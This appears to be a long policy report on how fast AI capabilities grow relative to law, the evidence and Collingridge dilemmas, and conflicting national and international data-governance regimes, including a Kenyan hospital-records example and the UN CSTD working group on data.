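The Compact was adopted in September 2024, and the panel's first report came about 21 months later, in July 2026. The growth factor over that time is 2 raised to the number of doublings.

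| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 21 months | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Slow end of the panel's range | 3.0 | 8-fold |
| 4.6 months | The panel's chart, from October 2024 | 4.6 | 24-fold |
| 4 months | Fast end of the panel's range | 5.3 | almost 40-fold |
| 89 days | METR's trend for models since 2024 | 7.2 | about 145-fold |

The panel's figures therefore give a range of 8- to 40-fold. In the panel's chart, the doubling time shortens from 6.6 to 4.6 months around October 2024, just after governments adopted the Compact, so 24-fold is probably the best single estimate. The last row is more speculative because it assumes that a trend METR published in January 2026 continued until July. Guterres proposed the Compact in September 2021, and governments took three years to agree on a voluntary text. Even at the slow rate, three years is enough time for five doublings.

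METR has since found signs of further acceleration. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined the company's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

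In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, estimated how much help from AI it would take to double overall progress. Progress also comes from more computing power, so algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, which must then rise four- to ninefold. Cotra settled on about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. But if it is even roughly right, AI is speeding up its own development, while diplomatic conferences are not speeding up comparably.

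On 20 November METR published new tests, including more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress is still exponential on tasks that a computer can check. Progress is weaker where the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees considered none of the evaluations useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

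### What the doubling does not show about risk

A 24-fold longer time horizon does not mean that AI is 24 times as capable, or 24 times as dangerous. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), also found the trend more robust than the individual scores. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

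The tasks are also mostly software tasks. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because computers can check the answers automatically. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with what OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. This is a serious problem for anyone using the chart to forecast when AI will do a year's work unaided. It is less of a problem for the premise that technology outpaces law, which would hold even if AI improved much more slowly.

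Risk also depends on who uses a system, what they connect it to and how often it has to succeed. A model that fails half the time is too unreliable to run a power station but good enough for a hacker who can try a hundred times. Although METR found fast progress, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. It still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

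Not all law has to keep up with technology. Fraud is illegal whether the fraudster uses a cloned voice or a forged letter, and a duty to pay for damage still applies when a new model comes out. The panel itself wrote that most of the instruments needed already exist. Rapid change is mainly a problem for rules that specify a technology in detail, and for officials who don't know what current systems can do. It is a reason for governments to pool regular measurements, which few of them could afford alone. Whether they also need common rules depends on what the measurements show.

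### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

The last step of the argument is that policymakers should act before they have proof because technology changes fast. This step rests on what the panel calls the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

Part of the delay is scientific, since studies take time and models change in the meantime. Another part comes from secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company could give that reason because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals or because it worries about a dangerous race. In either case, governments cannot see why METR reached its conclusions.

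The problem is much older than modern AI. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, when it is still easy to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have often built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, when few cars used it, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021.

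Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, set out the problem in *The social control of technology* as a formal dilemma, which the original had not done. A technology is either at an early stage, when we don't know what to change, or at a late stage, when change is difficult, and both have bad consequences. This version makes it easy to see the weak point, which is that there may be a period in between when people know something and can still act. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that the problem is not a true dilemma.

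The two dilemmas differ in why control can come too late. In Collingridge's version, the technology becomes entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control, though they can still lose, as the lead industry did. In the panel's version, the technology may have moved on before the evidence arrives, and some mistakes are irreversible. For example, a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

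The panel considers the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. All would lengthen the middle period by producing knowledge earlier. None requires a global rule about what companies may build, although some would require companies to disclose more.

Governments do not need proof before they act. If a testing requirement cost a billion dollars a year and halved the chance of an accident costing a trillion, it would pay for itself as long as the yearly chance of that accident without the tests was above 0.2%. But nobody can say whether the real chance is above or below such a figure. Delaying useful technology also does harm. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can blind diabetics. The case for early action is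 good where the harm would be very large or irreversible and the safeguard is cheap, but poor where the safeguard would hold back something useful to avoid a harm that courts could put right afterwards.

### Early rules can be wrong

The main objection to acting early is that legislators will regulate the technology they know. In its AI Act of 2024, the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers have since greatly improved models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and a limit based on training does not count that computation. Compliance costs can also protect large companies from competition. A company with a thousand lawyers can afford a licensing procedure that would put a competitor with ten employees out of business, so large companies have an interest in helping to write it.

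Collingridge himself wanted decision-makers to choose options they could easily reverse if they proved wrong, rather than rely on better prediction. The EU has done some of this, since the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without passing a new law. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* recommends experimental governance, in which regulators, companies and others work together early and adjust the rules as they learn. That would help with frozen designs but might make entrenchment worse, because the companies that can spare staff for years of consultation are usually the largest ones.

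The objection that technology outpaces law is stronger for global rules, because states normally have to negotiate and ratify changes to a treaty. But a treaty can allow for faster changes. In 1987, when scientists were still establishing what caused the hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the suspected chemicals. The protocol also let them tighten the limits on listed chemicals later without a new round of ratification. A global AI rule would need a similar provision. It would also work better if it required an outcome, such as an independent test before release, instead of setting a fixed technical threshold.

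### Do the rules have to be global?

National and regional laws can often be passed sooner than global rules. The European Union passed its binding AI Act months before governments adopted the Compact. Companies that want European customers have to comply wherever they are based, so one large market's rules can influence products elsewhere. Governments can also learn what works by comparing different approaches.

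The Advisory Board complained that early national laws diverge. It found some of them "fundamentally contradictory", without comparable standards for evaluating systems. That is mainly an argument for compatible tests and definitions, which countries can agree on without a common law. A regional law also fails when a government fears that its own safeguards will hand the lead to a rival, as in the payoff table. The European Union cannot stop another country from building an untested model, though it can keep that model out of its own market.

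A harder objection for supporters of the UN is that an agreement among a few states may be enough. In 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models and those in China 35, against 13 in the rest of the world, so two governments have jurisdiction over nearly nine in ten. A few companies, chiefly ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA, also dominate the supply of advanced chips. Two or three governments could negotiate faster than 193 and detect cheating more easily. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals through bilateral agreements, though it is unclear whether the United States and China would accept such limits on AI.

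An agreement among the few countries that build a technology has two weaknesses. It covers only its members, and another country may catch up as the techniques spread. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a wider treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, four years before they first agreed to limit their own arsenals, because a deal between the two of them could not have stopped anyone else from building a bomb. The builders might also set rules that suit themselves, leaving everyone else with the risks and no say. The panel found that poorer countries are disproportionately exposed to AI misuse because they have fewer resources to protect themselves.

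For the most dangerous systems, though, the objection is largely right. If the aim is to stop two leading countries from cutting back on safety tests in a race, an agreement between those two matters most, and a global agreement without them would achieve little. The UN could still spread the rule to countries that join the race later and give other countries a place to object.

Finally, a global authority could be abused. To enforce limits on AI, it would need to inspect data centres and forbid some models, and a government or company that gained control of it could use those powers against its rivals or critics. Many UN member states censor their citizens. People could not escape a bad global regulator by moving abroad, as they can a national one. A worldwide dictatorship would also count as an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense.

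No body that the UN has set up for AI has close to such powers. The panel's mandate forbids it even to prescribe policy. A treaty could also limit inspectors to a narrow list of systems, let courts review their decisions and require states to renew the inspectors' mandate every few years. These protections would help, but the objection grows stronger with each power that states add. A would-be tyrant could gain a great deal of power from a body that licenses all advanced computing, but very little from a shared register of AI incidents.

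## What data governance regulates and why national rules conflict

Data rules would restrict even a shared register of AI incidents. If a chatbot harmed a patient in Berlin, the report might contain her medical details, and European law limits who may send those to another country. China and the United States restrict other kinds of data for other reasons. Governments disagree about the purpose of data rules, so better drafting would remove only some of the conflicts.

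### What makes data hard to govern

Property law works best for things that only one person can use at a time, but many people can use the same data at once. Economists call such goods non-rival. A hospital that gives a company a copy of its X-rays still has the X-rays, and the company can pass on another copy without anyone noticing. This is a reason to share data, since an extra user costs almost nothing. It also makes theft harder to remedy, because a court can order a thief to return a file, as it would a stolen car, but nobody can be sure that every copy is gone.

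One person's data also reveals things about other people. In 2018 the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied a consumer DNA database of 1.28 million people. They estimated that about 60% of searches for a person of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Such a match can be enough for the police to identify someone who never took a DNA test.

*Too Much Data* (2022), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, explains how this lowers the price of personal data. Once a company has bought data from people similar to Ben, it can predict most of what it wants to know about him. It will therefore pay him little for his own data, and he has little privacy left to protect by refusing to sell. People can end up selling their data for less than their privacy is worth to them as a group. Consent forms have the same weakness, because each person decides alone.

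The value of data comes largely from pooling it. A single heart scan is worth almost nothing to a software company, but a hundred thousand scans, with records of who later had a heart attack, can train a diagnostic tool. Pooling makes each patient's contribution hard to measure and gives an advantage to whoever already holds a large collection.

Data can fall under several countries' laws at once. An American company may store a Brazilian's photographs in Ireland and Singapore, and all four governments may have a legal claim on them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers served with a valid warrant must hand over the data, wherever they store it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally recognises such foreign orders only if they are based on an international agreement.

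Steve MacFeely, the OECD's chief statistician, told a panel that "very few countries control the data in their country", according to Digital Watch's *Data first in the AI era* (2025). The claim is too strong if control means legal power, since a government can fine a cloud company that has local customers, but it is fairer as a description of where the files are. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, drew a similar lesson from the panel in its own *Data first in the AI era* (2025), which says that national and regional rules have limited effect because data crosses borders so easily.

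### Kinds of data and the aims of the rules

Personal data is information about an identifiable person. Everything else, such as readings from a wind turbine, is non-personal. The boundary depends on what else people know. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded records can be personal data for the organisation that has the key, but not necessarily for a recipient with no realistic way of identifying anyone.

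Public-interest data and AI training data are defined by how the data is used. Public-interest data helps people beyond those who hold it, as infection counts do in an epidemic. The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism wanted separate arrangements for this data so it could move more easily across borders and between companies and governments. Training data is any data a developer uses to build a model. A set of hospital records can be personal data, public-interest data and training data at the same time, so a law written for one category often conflicts with a law written for another.

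The rules also have separate aims. For hospital records they are:

- **Privacy:** who learns about a patient's illness, and for what purposes they may use the information.
- **Security:** whether outsiders can steal, alter or lock the records.
- **Ownership:** who may decide what happens to the records, or sell them.
- **Access:** which doctors, researchers and officials can use them.
- **Benefit-sharing:** who gains when somebody makes money from them.

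Data security does not guarantee privacy, since a hospital could keep its records secure and still sell them to an advertiser. Strict privacy rules, in turn, can prevent medical researchers from using those records. The book *International Trade Law and Global Data Governance* treats government access and competition as further policy areas. Government access is especially difficult because a state may require companies to store data domestically in the name of security, which makes the data easier for its own police to read.

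### Where data governance meets AI governance

An AI system can be dangerous without using anyone's personal data. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, and engineers could train a weapon in a simulator in a similar way. Even a perfect data law would not set out who must test such a system, who may switch it off or who is liable if it kills someone.

The two fields overlap when developers train and use models. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that works on data for development, distinguishes training data from inference data, meaning the prompts and files that people give a finished model. A company can delete a prompt, but training can leave information in the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, and developers may carry that information over into later versions. Removing it is difficult and sometimes impossible.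 The Partnership also warns that developers may move training to countries with weak data protection, although it does not report how often this happens.

Control over training data might reduce catastrophic risks too. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lost little general ability and resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text) of the missing material. But these were small models, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A privacy regulator would have had no reason to order the filtering, because most of the removed text was not about identifiable people.

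### The EU: protection must continue abroad

MacFeely described three "digital kingdoms", in which sovereignty over data lies with the individual, the state or companies. He did not name the places, but he most likely meant the EU, China and the United States, respectively. The labels are crude, but they help explain why each government finds the others' rules inadequate.

Under the GDPR, personal data may leave the EU only if its protection continues. The simplest route is an adequacy decision. Rijo explains in *Explaining data adequacy* (2026) that the European Commission makes this decision when it finds that a country, or part of one, protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Data can then flow there without extra safeguards. Otherwise, an exporter can use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has approved and in which the foreign recipient promises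 to follow European principles. Because a contract does not bind a foreign intelligence service, the exporter must also check whether local law, especially on surveillance, would prevent the recipient from keeping that promise.

The EU's highest court struck down two earlier data-transfer arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The current one, the Data Privacy Framework, covers American companies that certify they follow its principles. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's 2023 decision approving it, as Wery reports in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (2025).

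In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices most of the certified companies. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the campaign group noyb, argues that the ruling has major implications for transfers because European law requires independent supervision. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who brought both earlier cases, announced another legal challenge in July (Rath, *Datentransfers in die USA*, 2026). In November, the officials who run the framework on each side said that the ruling did not threaten it, though they have an obvious interest in saying so (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). The General Court's judgment does little to settle the question, because it came before the American ruling. Until the EU's highest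 court decides, companies can use the framework, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

### China and the United States: security controls

China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data and "important data" in the country. Under rules from 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it exports important data, personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers may need only a standard contract or a certificate, and some need neither. Officials assess the risk to national security and the public interest as well as to the people whose data is exported.

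The United States has separate federal laws for sectors such as health and finance instead of a general privacy law, and for years it pressed other countries to let data flow freely. In 2023 it withdrew its support for binding rules on data flows in the World Trade Organization (WTO) talks. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has prohibited or restricted deals that would give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela access to bulk sensitive data on Americans. "Bulk" can mean the genomes of more than 100 people or the health records of more than 10,000. The rule covers even encrypted or de-identified data, whereas the GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data.

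A health file on 20,000 people would therefore need a government assessment to leave China and adequate protection at its destination to leave the EU. Under the Justice Department's rule, an American company could still send it to almost any country except the six that the rule names. Each system is fairly coherent on its own, but complying with one does little to show compliance with the others.

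The American government still seeks free flow of data elsewhere. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) shows that, in tariff deals with nine partners, the government sought digital commitments, including on data flows, by threatening higher tariffs on other goods.

### Frameworks between countries

The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981 is the nearest thing to a global privacy treaty, with 55 parties, including Mexico, Senegal and Uruguay. Its 2018 update, Convention 108+, requires each party to meet common standards. In return, other parties generally may not block data transfers to it on privacy grounds alone, though there are exceptions, including for members of a regional system such as the EU. The update needed ratification by 38 parties to take effect and was still a few short in mid-2025.

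Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, an accredited body certifies a company after checking its practices against a common set of requirements. Regulators in participating countries can act if the company breaks its promises. The founders include the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and the first certificates became available in June 2025. Certification is easier to arrange than a treaty, but it does not override national law or satisfy the GDPR.

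"Data free flow with trust" is looser still. It is a slogan for making different systems work together, and it has no licence or list of approved countries. Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, proposed it in 2019, and officials now pursue it through the G7 and the OECD. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the declaration that launched the related trade talks.

The African Union's Data Policy Framework of 2022 is also voluntary. It encourages member states to pass compatible laws, set up data protection authorities and let data move within Africa, while keeping enough control over it to build local industries. The Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data binds the states that ratify it, but took nine years to get the fifteen ratifications it needed to enter into force.

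### Trade rules and the WTO

Some regional trade agreements go further than any of these frameworks. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement, requires members to let business data cross borders unless a restriction serves a legitimate public purpose and is no wider than necessary. The EU has binding digital trade agreements with Singapore, Korea and Canada, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital trade policy* (2024).

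The WTO has no equivalent rule. Its members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", and renewed the promise roughly every two years. Jose describes this moratorium as soft law that no member could enforce through a WTO dispute. Members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. If someone in Jakarta downloads a foreign film, a narrow reading exempts only the signal from duty, while a broad one also exempts the film, which accounts for nearly all the value.

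In March 2026 ministers met in Cameroon and failed to renew the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Brazil and Türkiye wanted two more years, while the United States wanted an extension to the end of 2030. The moratorium lapsed. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, and 23 members promised not to charge one another such duties. In October the WTO's General Council again made no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Widespread digital tariffs seem unlikely soon, since customs officers would have to decide where a download came from, what it was worth and when it entered the country.

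Sixty-seven WTO members, with about 70% of world trade, have adopted an Agreement on Electronic Commerce and intend to apply it among themselves once 45 of them have formally accepted it, eTrade for all reports. They aim to bring it into force in mid-2027, according to MLex's *WTO members target mid-2027 entry into force of e-commerce agreement* (2026). The agreement would ban customs duties on electronic transmissions between parties and require each party to have a law protecting personal data, according to a factsheet in DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026).

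The group has not managed to add the agreement to WTO law, which requires consensus. In July, India and Pakistan challenged its use of WTO staff and institutions, and the United States said that it was "not a WTO agreement", according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October, the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold countries' acceptances of the agreement, and the EU defended her, according to the blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

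Even if the agreement takes effect, it will not settle the conflict over data, because negotiators left out the proposed rules on data flows. *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024), by the technology industry group CCIA, notes this omission and also objects to an exception for privacy laws. Under a March 2024 draft of the WTO's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, a country could restrict transfers to protect personal data as long as its law offered some general means of making them, as the GDPR does. A total ban on data exports would not qualify for the exception, but it might not break the agreement either, since the agreement has no rule on data flows.

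### Patient records in three countries

Suppose a hospital in Kisumu, in western Kenya, stores the records of 50,000 patients with a cloud company in Ireland, and an American developer wants to use them to train a diagnostic model.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health records as sensitive. A hospital needs a lawful reason to collect them and should use them only for purposes compatible with the reason it collected them. A patient's consent to treatment does not cover the use of their records to train a commercial product. Regulations from 2021 also require health care providers to keep at least one working copy of the data in Kenya.

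**Storage in Ireland.** To process sensitive data abroad, the hospital needs the patients' consent and confirmation that appropriate safeguards are in place. The GDPR applies to the Irish company storing the records because the company is established in the EU. The company must keep the records secure and follow the hospital's instructions, but hiring it does not by itself bring the hospital under the GDPR. If the company belongs to an American group, US authorities might also demand the records under the CLOUD Act, and the company could face conflicting legal duties.

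**Transfer to the United States.** The Irish company needs a legal route under the GDPR, such as the developer's certification under the Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses. Kenyan law separately requires consent and safeguards for this new use. A European finding that US data protection is adequate does not bind Kenya's data commissioner, so the transfer could be lawful in Ireland but unlawful in Kenya. Conversely, a European court could suspend the GDPR route even if every patient consented.

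Federal health privacy law covers American health care providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually wouldn't apply to a developer that obtained foreign records to train a model. The bulk data rule protects data on Americans, so it would bar the developer from selling the records of 50,000 Americans to a Chinese company, but not those of 50,000 Kenyans. The developer's contract or certification might forbid selling the foreign records, and the patients may be able to enforce standard clauses in an Irish court if they learn of the sale.

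If a patient withdraws her consent after the model has been trained, the hospital and the cloud company can delete her record, but it may be impossible to remove what the model learned from it. If the model can reproduce records, sending it to a fourth country might count as exporting personal data, and regulators have no common test for that. If the hospital later buys the model, none of these data laws entitles it to a discount or its patients to a share of the profits.

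Properly anonymising the records would remove most of the privacy duties, but it would not bring Kenyans any closer to sharing in the benefits. A related dispute reached Kenya's High Court, which in December 2025 suspended the health data provisions of a cooperation agreement with the United States while it considered a challenge.

### What data localisation costs

Data localisation means requiring companies to store or process data inside a country. Some laws, like Kenya's, require only a local copy, while others forbid sending the data abroad. Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli counted 67 such measures in 35 countries in 2017 and 144 in 62 countries by 2021. They did the study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank partly funded by technology companies.

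They also used OECD data to score how restrictive each country's data rules were, and compared industries that depend heavily on data with others. Over five years, a one-point increase in the score was associated with a 7% fall in trade output, 2.9% lower productivity and a 1.5% rise in prices in industries that use data. These are correlations, even with controls, and countries that restrict data often have other policies that hurt trade.

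In *The Costs of Data Localisation* (2014), Matthias Bauer and colleagues at the European Centre for International Political Economy estimated how much new data rules would raise companies' costs, then used a model of the world economy to predict the effect on GDP. They predicted that GDP would be lower by 0.1% in India, 0.4% in the EU, 1.1% in China and 1.7% in Vietnam. The rules included privacy duties as well as localisation, so the figures don't isolate the effect of either.

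The OECD and the WTO estimated in a broader 2025 simulation that world GDP would fall by around 5% if every country blocked data flows completely. Abolishing all the rules would also reduce GDP, by about 1%, because people would trust digital services less. Combining open flows with safeguards would raise it by almost 2%. The ranking seems more believable than the exact numbers, which depend on how much value the modellers assigned to trust.

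The clearest measurement concerns the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after the law took effect. Two years later, the European firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing relative to the American ones. The researchers calculated that the law had made data about 20% more expensive for the European firms. Legislators wanted part of this reduction, since the GDPR requires companies not to keep data they don't need.

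There is fairly good evidence that data localisation raises costs, but poor evidence of how much. None of these studies estimates the value of preventing a foreign government from cutting off access to a country's hospital records.

### Does free flow send value abroad?

Many developing countries object to these calculations because they measure total output and show little about who receives it. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data argues that a small group of companies turns data from the global majority into AI products, often without adequate consent or payment. Workers in poorer countries label much of that data on short contracts, for low and irregular pay. Jose also reports worries that governments lose tariff revenue as books and films become downloads, and that young local firms have to compete with large, established ones before they can grow.

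Estimates of the lost revenue vary widely. Rashmi Banga, an economist at UNCTAD, put it at about $10 billion a year for developing countries in 2019, using the highest tariffs that WTO rules would let them charge. OECD researchers, using the lower rates that countries actually apply, later estimated it at about 0.1% of government revenue on average. Economists who favour the moratorium recommend taxing consumption instead, which treats foreign and local products alike. This suits governments with a working tax office, but many poorer countries find customs duties easier to collect. The alternative also carries a risk, because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services.

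The complaint about value is largely justified, but localisation is a weak remedy. If an American company builds a data centre in Nairobi to comply with a storage rule, Kenya gains some construction work and a few permanent jobs, but the profits still go to the software's owner. Small countries fare worst because a foreign company can leave. Kenya would probably gain more by licensing the hospital's records in exchange for a fee or free use of the finished model, and it would have more bargaining power if it negotiated alongside its neighbours.

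Some UN proposals for common data principles include benefit-sharing, which governments have already tried for one kind of data. Under the UN's biodiversity convention, they set up the Cali Fund in 2025 to collect money from companies that profit from genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes. Large companies are supposed to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue from products that use these sequences, but payment is voluntary and the early contributions were tiny.

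## The UN's search for common principles on data

The Cali Fund covers only genetic sequences. For data in general, UN members have not agreed on who may use it or who should profit from it. In 2023 the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism proposed a plan for reaching agreement by 2030. Governments adopted one part, a group to discuss principles, but gave it less authority than the Board had wanted.

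### The Decade, the Data Compact and the hub

The plan was to start with an International Decade for Data. The General Assembly proclaims international decades to bring attention and money to subjects such as drinking water and the oceans, but they are not binding. This one would mainly have set a timetable. Governments would announce it in the Global Digital Compact and then convene a core group of officials, companies and civil society to draft common principles. The Board wanted people whom the data describes to take part, and it wanted the group to build on existing texts such as the Open Data Charter, whose signatories promise to publish government data by default.

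States could then adopt the principles in a Global Data Compact before the end of 2030. This would have been separate from the Global Digital Compact. The model was the 2018 Global Compact for Migration, a voluntary text with 23 objectives, a list of possible actions under each, and a review every four years. A data version would bring together scattered obligations and standards and cover matters on which no binding law exists. The Board wanted it to give people and companies more control over data about them, balance privacy against access, and help governments and the UN share data with each other. The Board thought the document might eventually be a blueprint for a treaty.

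The migration compact is an awkward precedent for a data compact. The General Assembly endorsed it by 152 votes to five, with twelve abstentions, a year after the United States had left the talks. A compact like this can pass without everyone's support, but the majority cannot make a large country that rejects it comply. A data compact without the United States would lack the government with the most influence over the big cloud companies.

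The Board's most practical idea was a data impact hub to coordinate a network of "data first responders". These public bodies and companies would promise in advance to supply certain data in a crisis, under safeguards that everyone had already approved. If a flood hit, a phone company could immediately send the agreed data to the agreed recipient, without waiting for lawyers to negotiate. The Board did not say who would pay for the hub or what would happen to a company that broke its promise.

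### What governments kept

Under the fourth objective of the Global Digital Compact, governments promised to draw on existing privacy guidelines, develop data standards, and build open data systems for disaster warnings and crisis response. On data flows between countries, they agreed only to hold more consultations. The compact does not include a Decade for Data, a Global Data Compact or a hub. The open data systems are the closest equivalent to the hub, but they involve no advance commitments from companies.

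The core group survived in a weaker form. In paragraph 48 of the Compact, which ITU's *Interoperable data governance* reproduces, governments asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group on data governance "at all levels as relevant for development". The commission is a UN body of 43 states that meets once a year in Geneva. The working group's recommendations may cover four subjects:

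- fundamental principles of data governance
- interoperability, meaning the ability of national, regional and international data systems to work together
- sharing the benefits of data
- safe, secure and trusted data flows, including flows across borders

The word "may" allows the group to leave any of these out. Governments said they would build on its work, and on other bodies' work, as they pursue "common understandings", but they didn't promise to adopt what it writes. The Board's core group, by contrast, would have drafted a text for states to adopt.

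### How the working group decides

The group has 27 state members, including China, India, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States, and 27 non-state members. UNCTAD's *Working group on data governance at all levels* lists the non-state members, with eight from business, eight from civil society, seven from universities and four from technical organisations. Microsoft and Alibaba each have an employee in the group, but no mobile phone operator does. The European Commission, which administers the world's most influential privacy law, is one of 30 international bodies with observer status.

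A draft by the CSTD secretariat (2025) proposed ambitious terms of reference for the group, with "detailed proposals" on interoperability and benefit-sharing and "actionable options" for data flows. Members decided in May 2025 to start over. CSTD's *Terms of Reference* (2025), adopted that July, require only one output, a report on the group's progress.

CSTD's *Chair's Summary* (2025) of the first meeting records a disagreement over whether the group should write universal principles. The American delegation said that data governance belongs at the national level and that the group should exchange information and train officials instead. It also refused to reaffirm the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil and others wanted to keep the Compact's language on the goals and on equity. The Gambia and Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation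 IT for Change asked for remedies for unequal power over data. Members agreed on terms of reference that defined their mandate by citing paragraph 48 of the Compact without quoting it, which left the dispute for later.

Members also disagreed about how the report should handle disputes they could not resolve. Austria, Switzerland and many others wanted it to record the differing views. The United States maintained that even a summary of dissent needed consensus, which would have allowed any member to block it. Under the rule they adopted, the Chair describes an unresolved dispute in a "Chair's note", on which members may comment. The Chair may not present any side as the majority or the minority. This protects small delegations from pressure, but readers of the report will not be able to tell whether one member objected to a principle or thirty did.

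### The drafts and the unfinished report

The group originally planned to hold six meetings and finish by April 2026. Its first chair, Péter Major of Hungary, died in 2025, and Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, Brazil's ambassador to the WTO, replaced him. The group split its work into four tracks, one for each subject in its mandate, and surveyed its members and observers. Each track received between 23 and 31 responses, which the secretariat turned into draft papers. Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* summarises these drafts.

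The paper on principles proposed a baseline centred on people and their rights, and listed conflicts that the baseline would not resolve, such as those between openness and privacy, and between national sovereignty and the free flow of data. The paper on interoperability distinguished technical, semantic, cultural and legal layers. A semantic problem arises, for example, when two hospitals both record that a patient has "recovered" but mean different things. The paper also warned that making systems work together could lower data protection standards and strengthen dominant companies. The paper on benefits counted social, cultural and environmental gains as well as financial ones, and called for more research on who receives them.

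Alejandro Saucedo, a member from the online retailer Zalando, named six technical foundations at the first meeting, including a shared classification of data and a way to trace where data came from. The four tracks also depend on each other. A country deciding whether to let its health data go abroad will want to know what it gets in return, so data flows and benefit-sharing become part of the same negotiation. Gurumurthy (2026), in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, urged the group to treat the tracks together.

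Members discussed a first full draft, the "zero draft", in June 2026, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data quotes a sentence from it calling for "coordinated governance approaches" across data and AI. The Partnership also discusses several principles that matter especially for AI:

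- **Provenance:** developers should be able to trace training data to its source and know what anyone has done to it since.
- **Quality and representativeness:** data should be accurate, and should reflect the people or things that it is supposed to describe.
- **Purpose limitation:** whoever collects data for one purpose should not freely use it for another.

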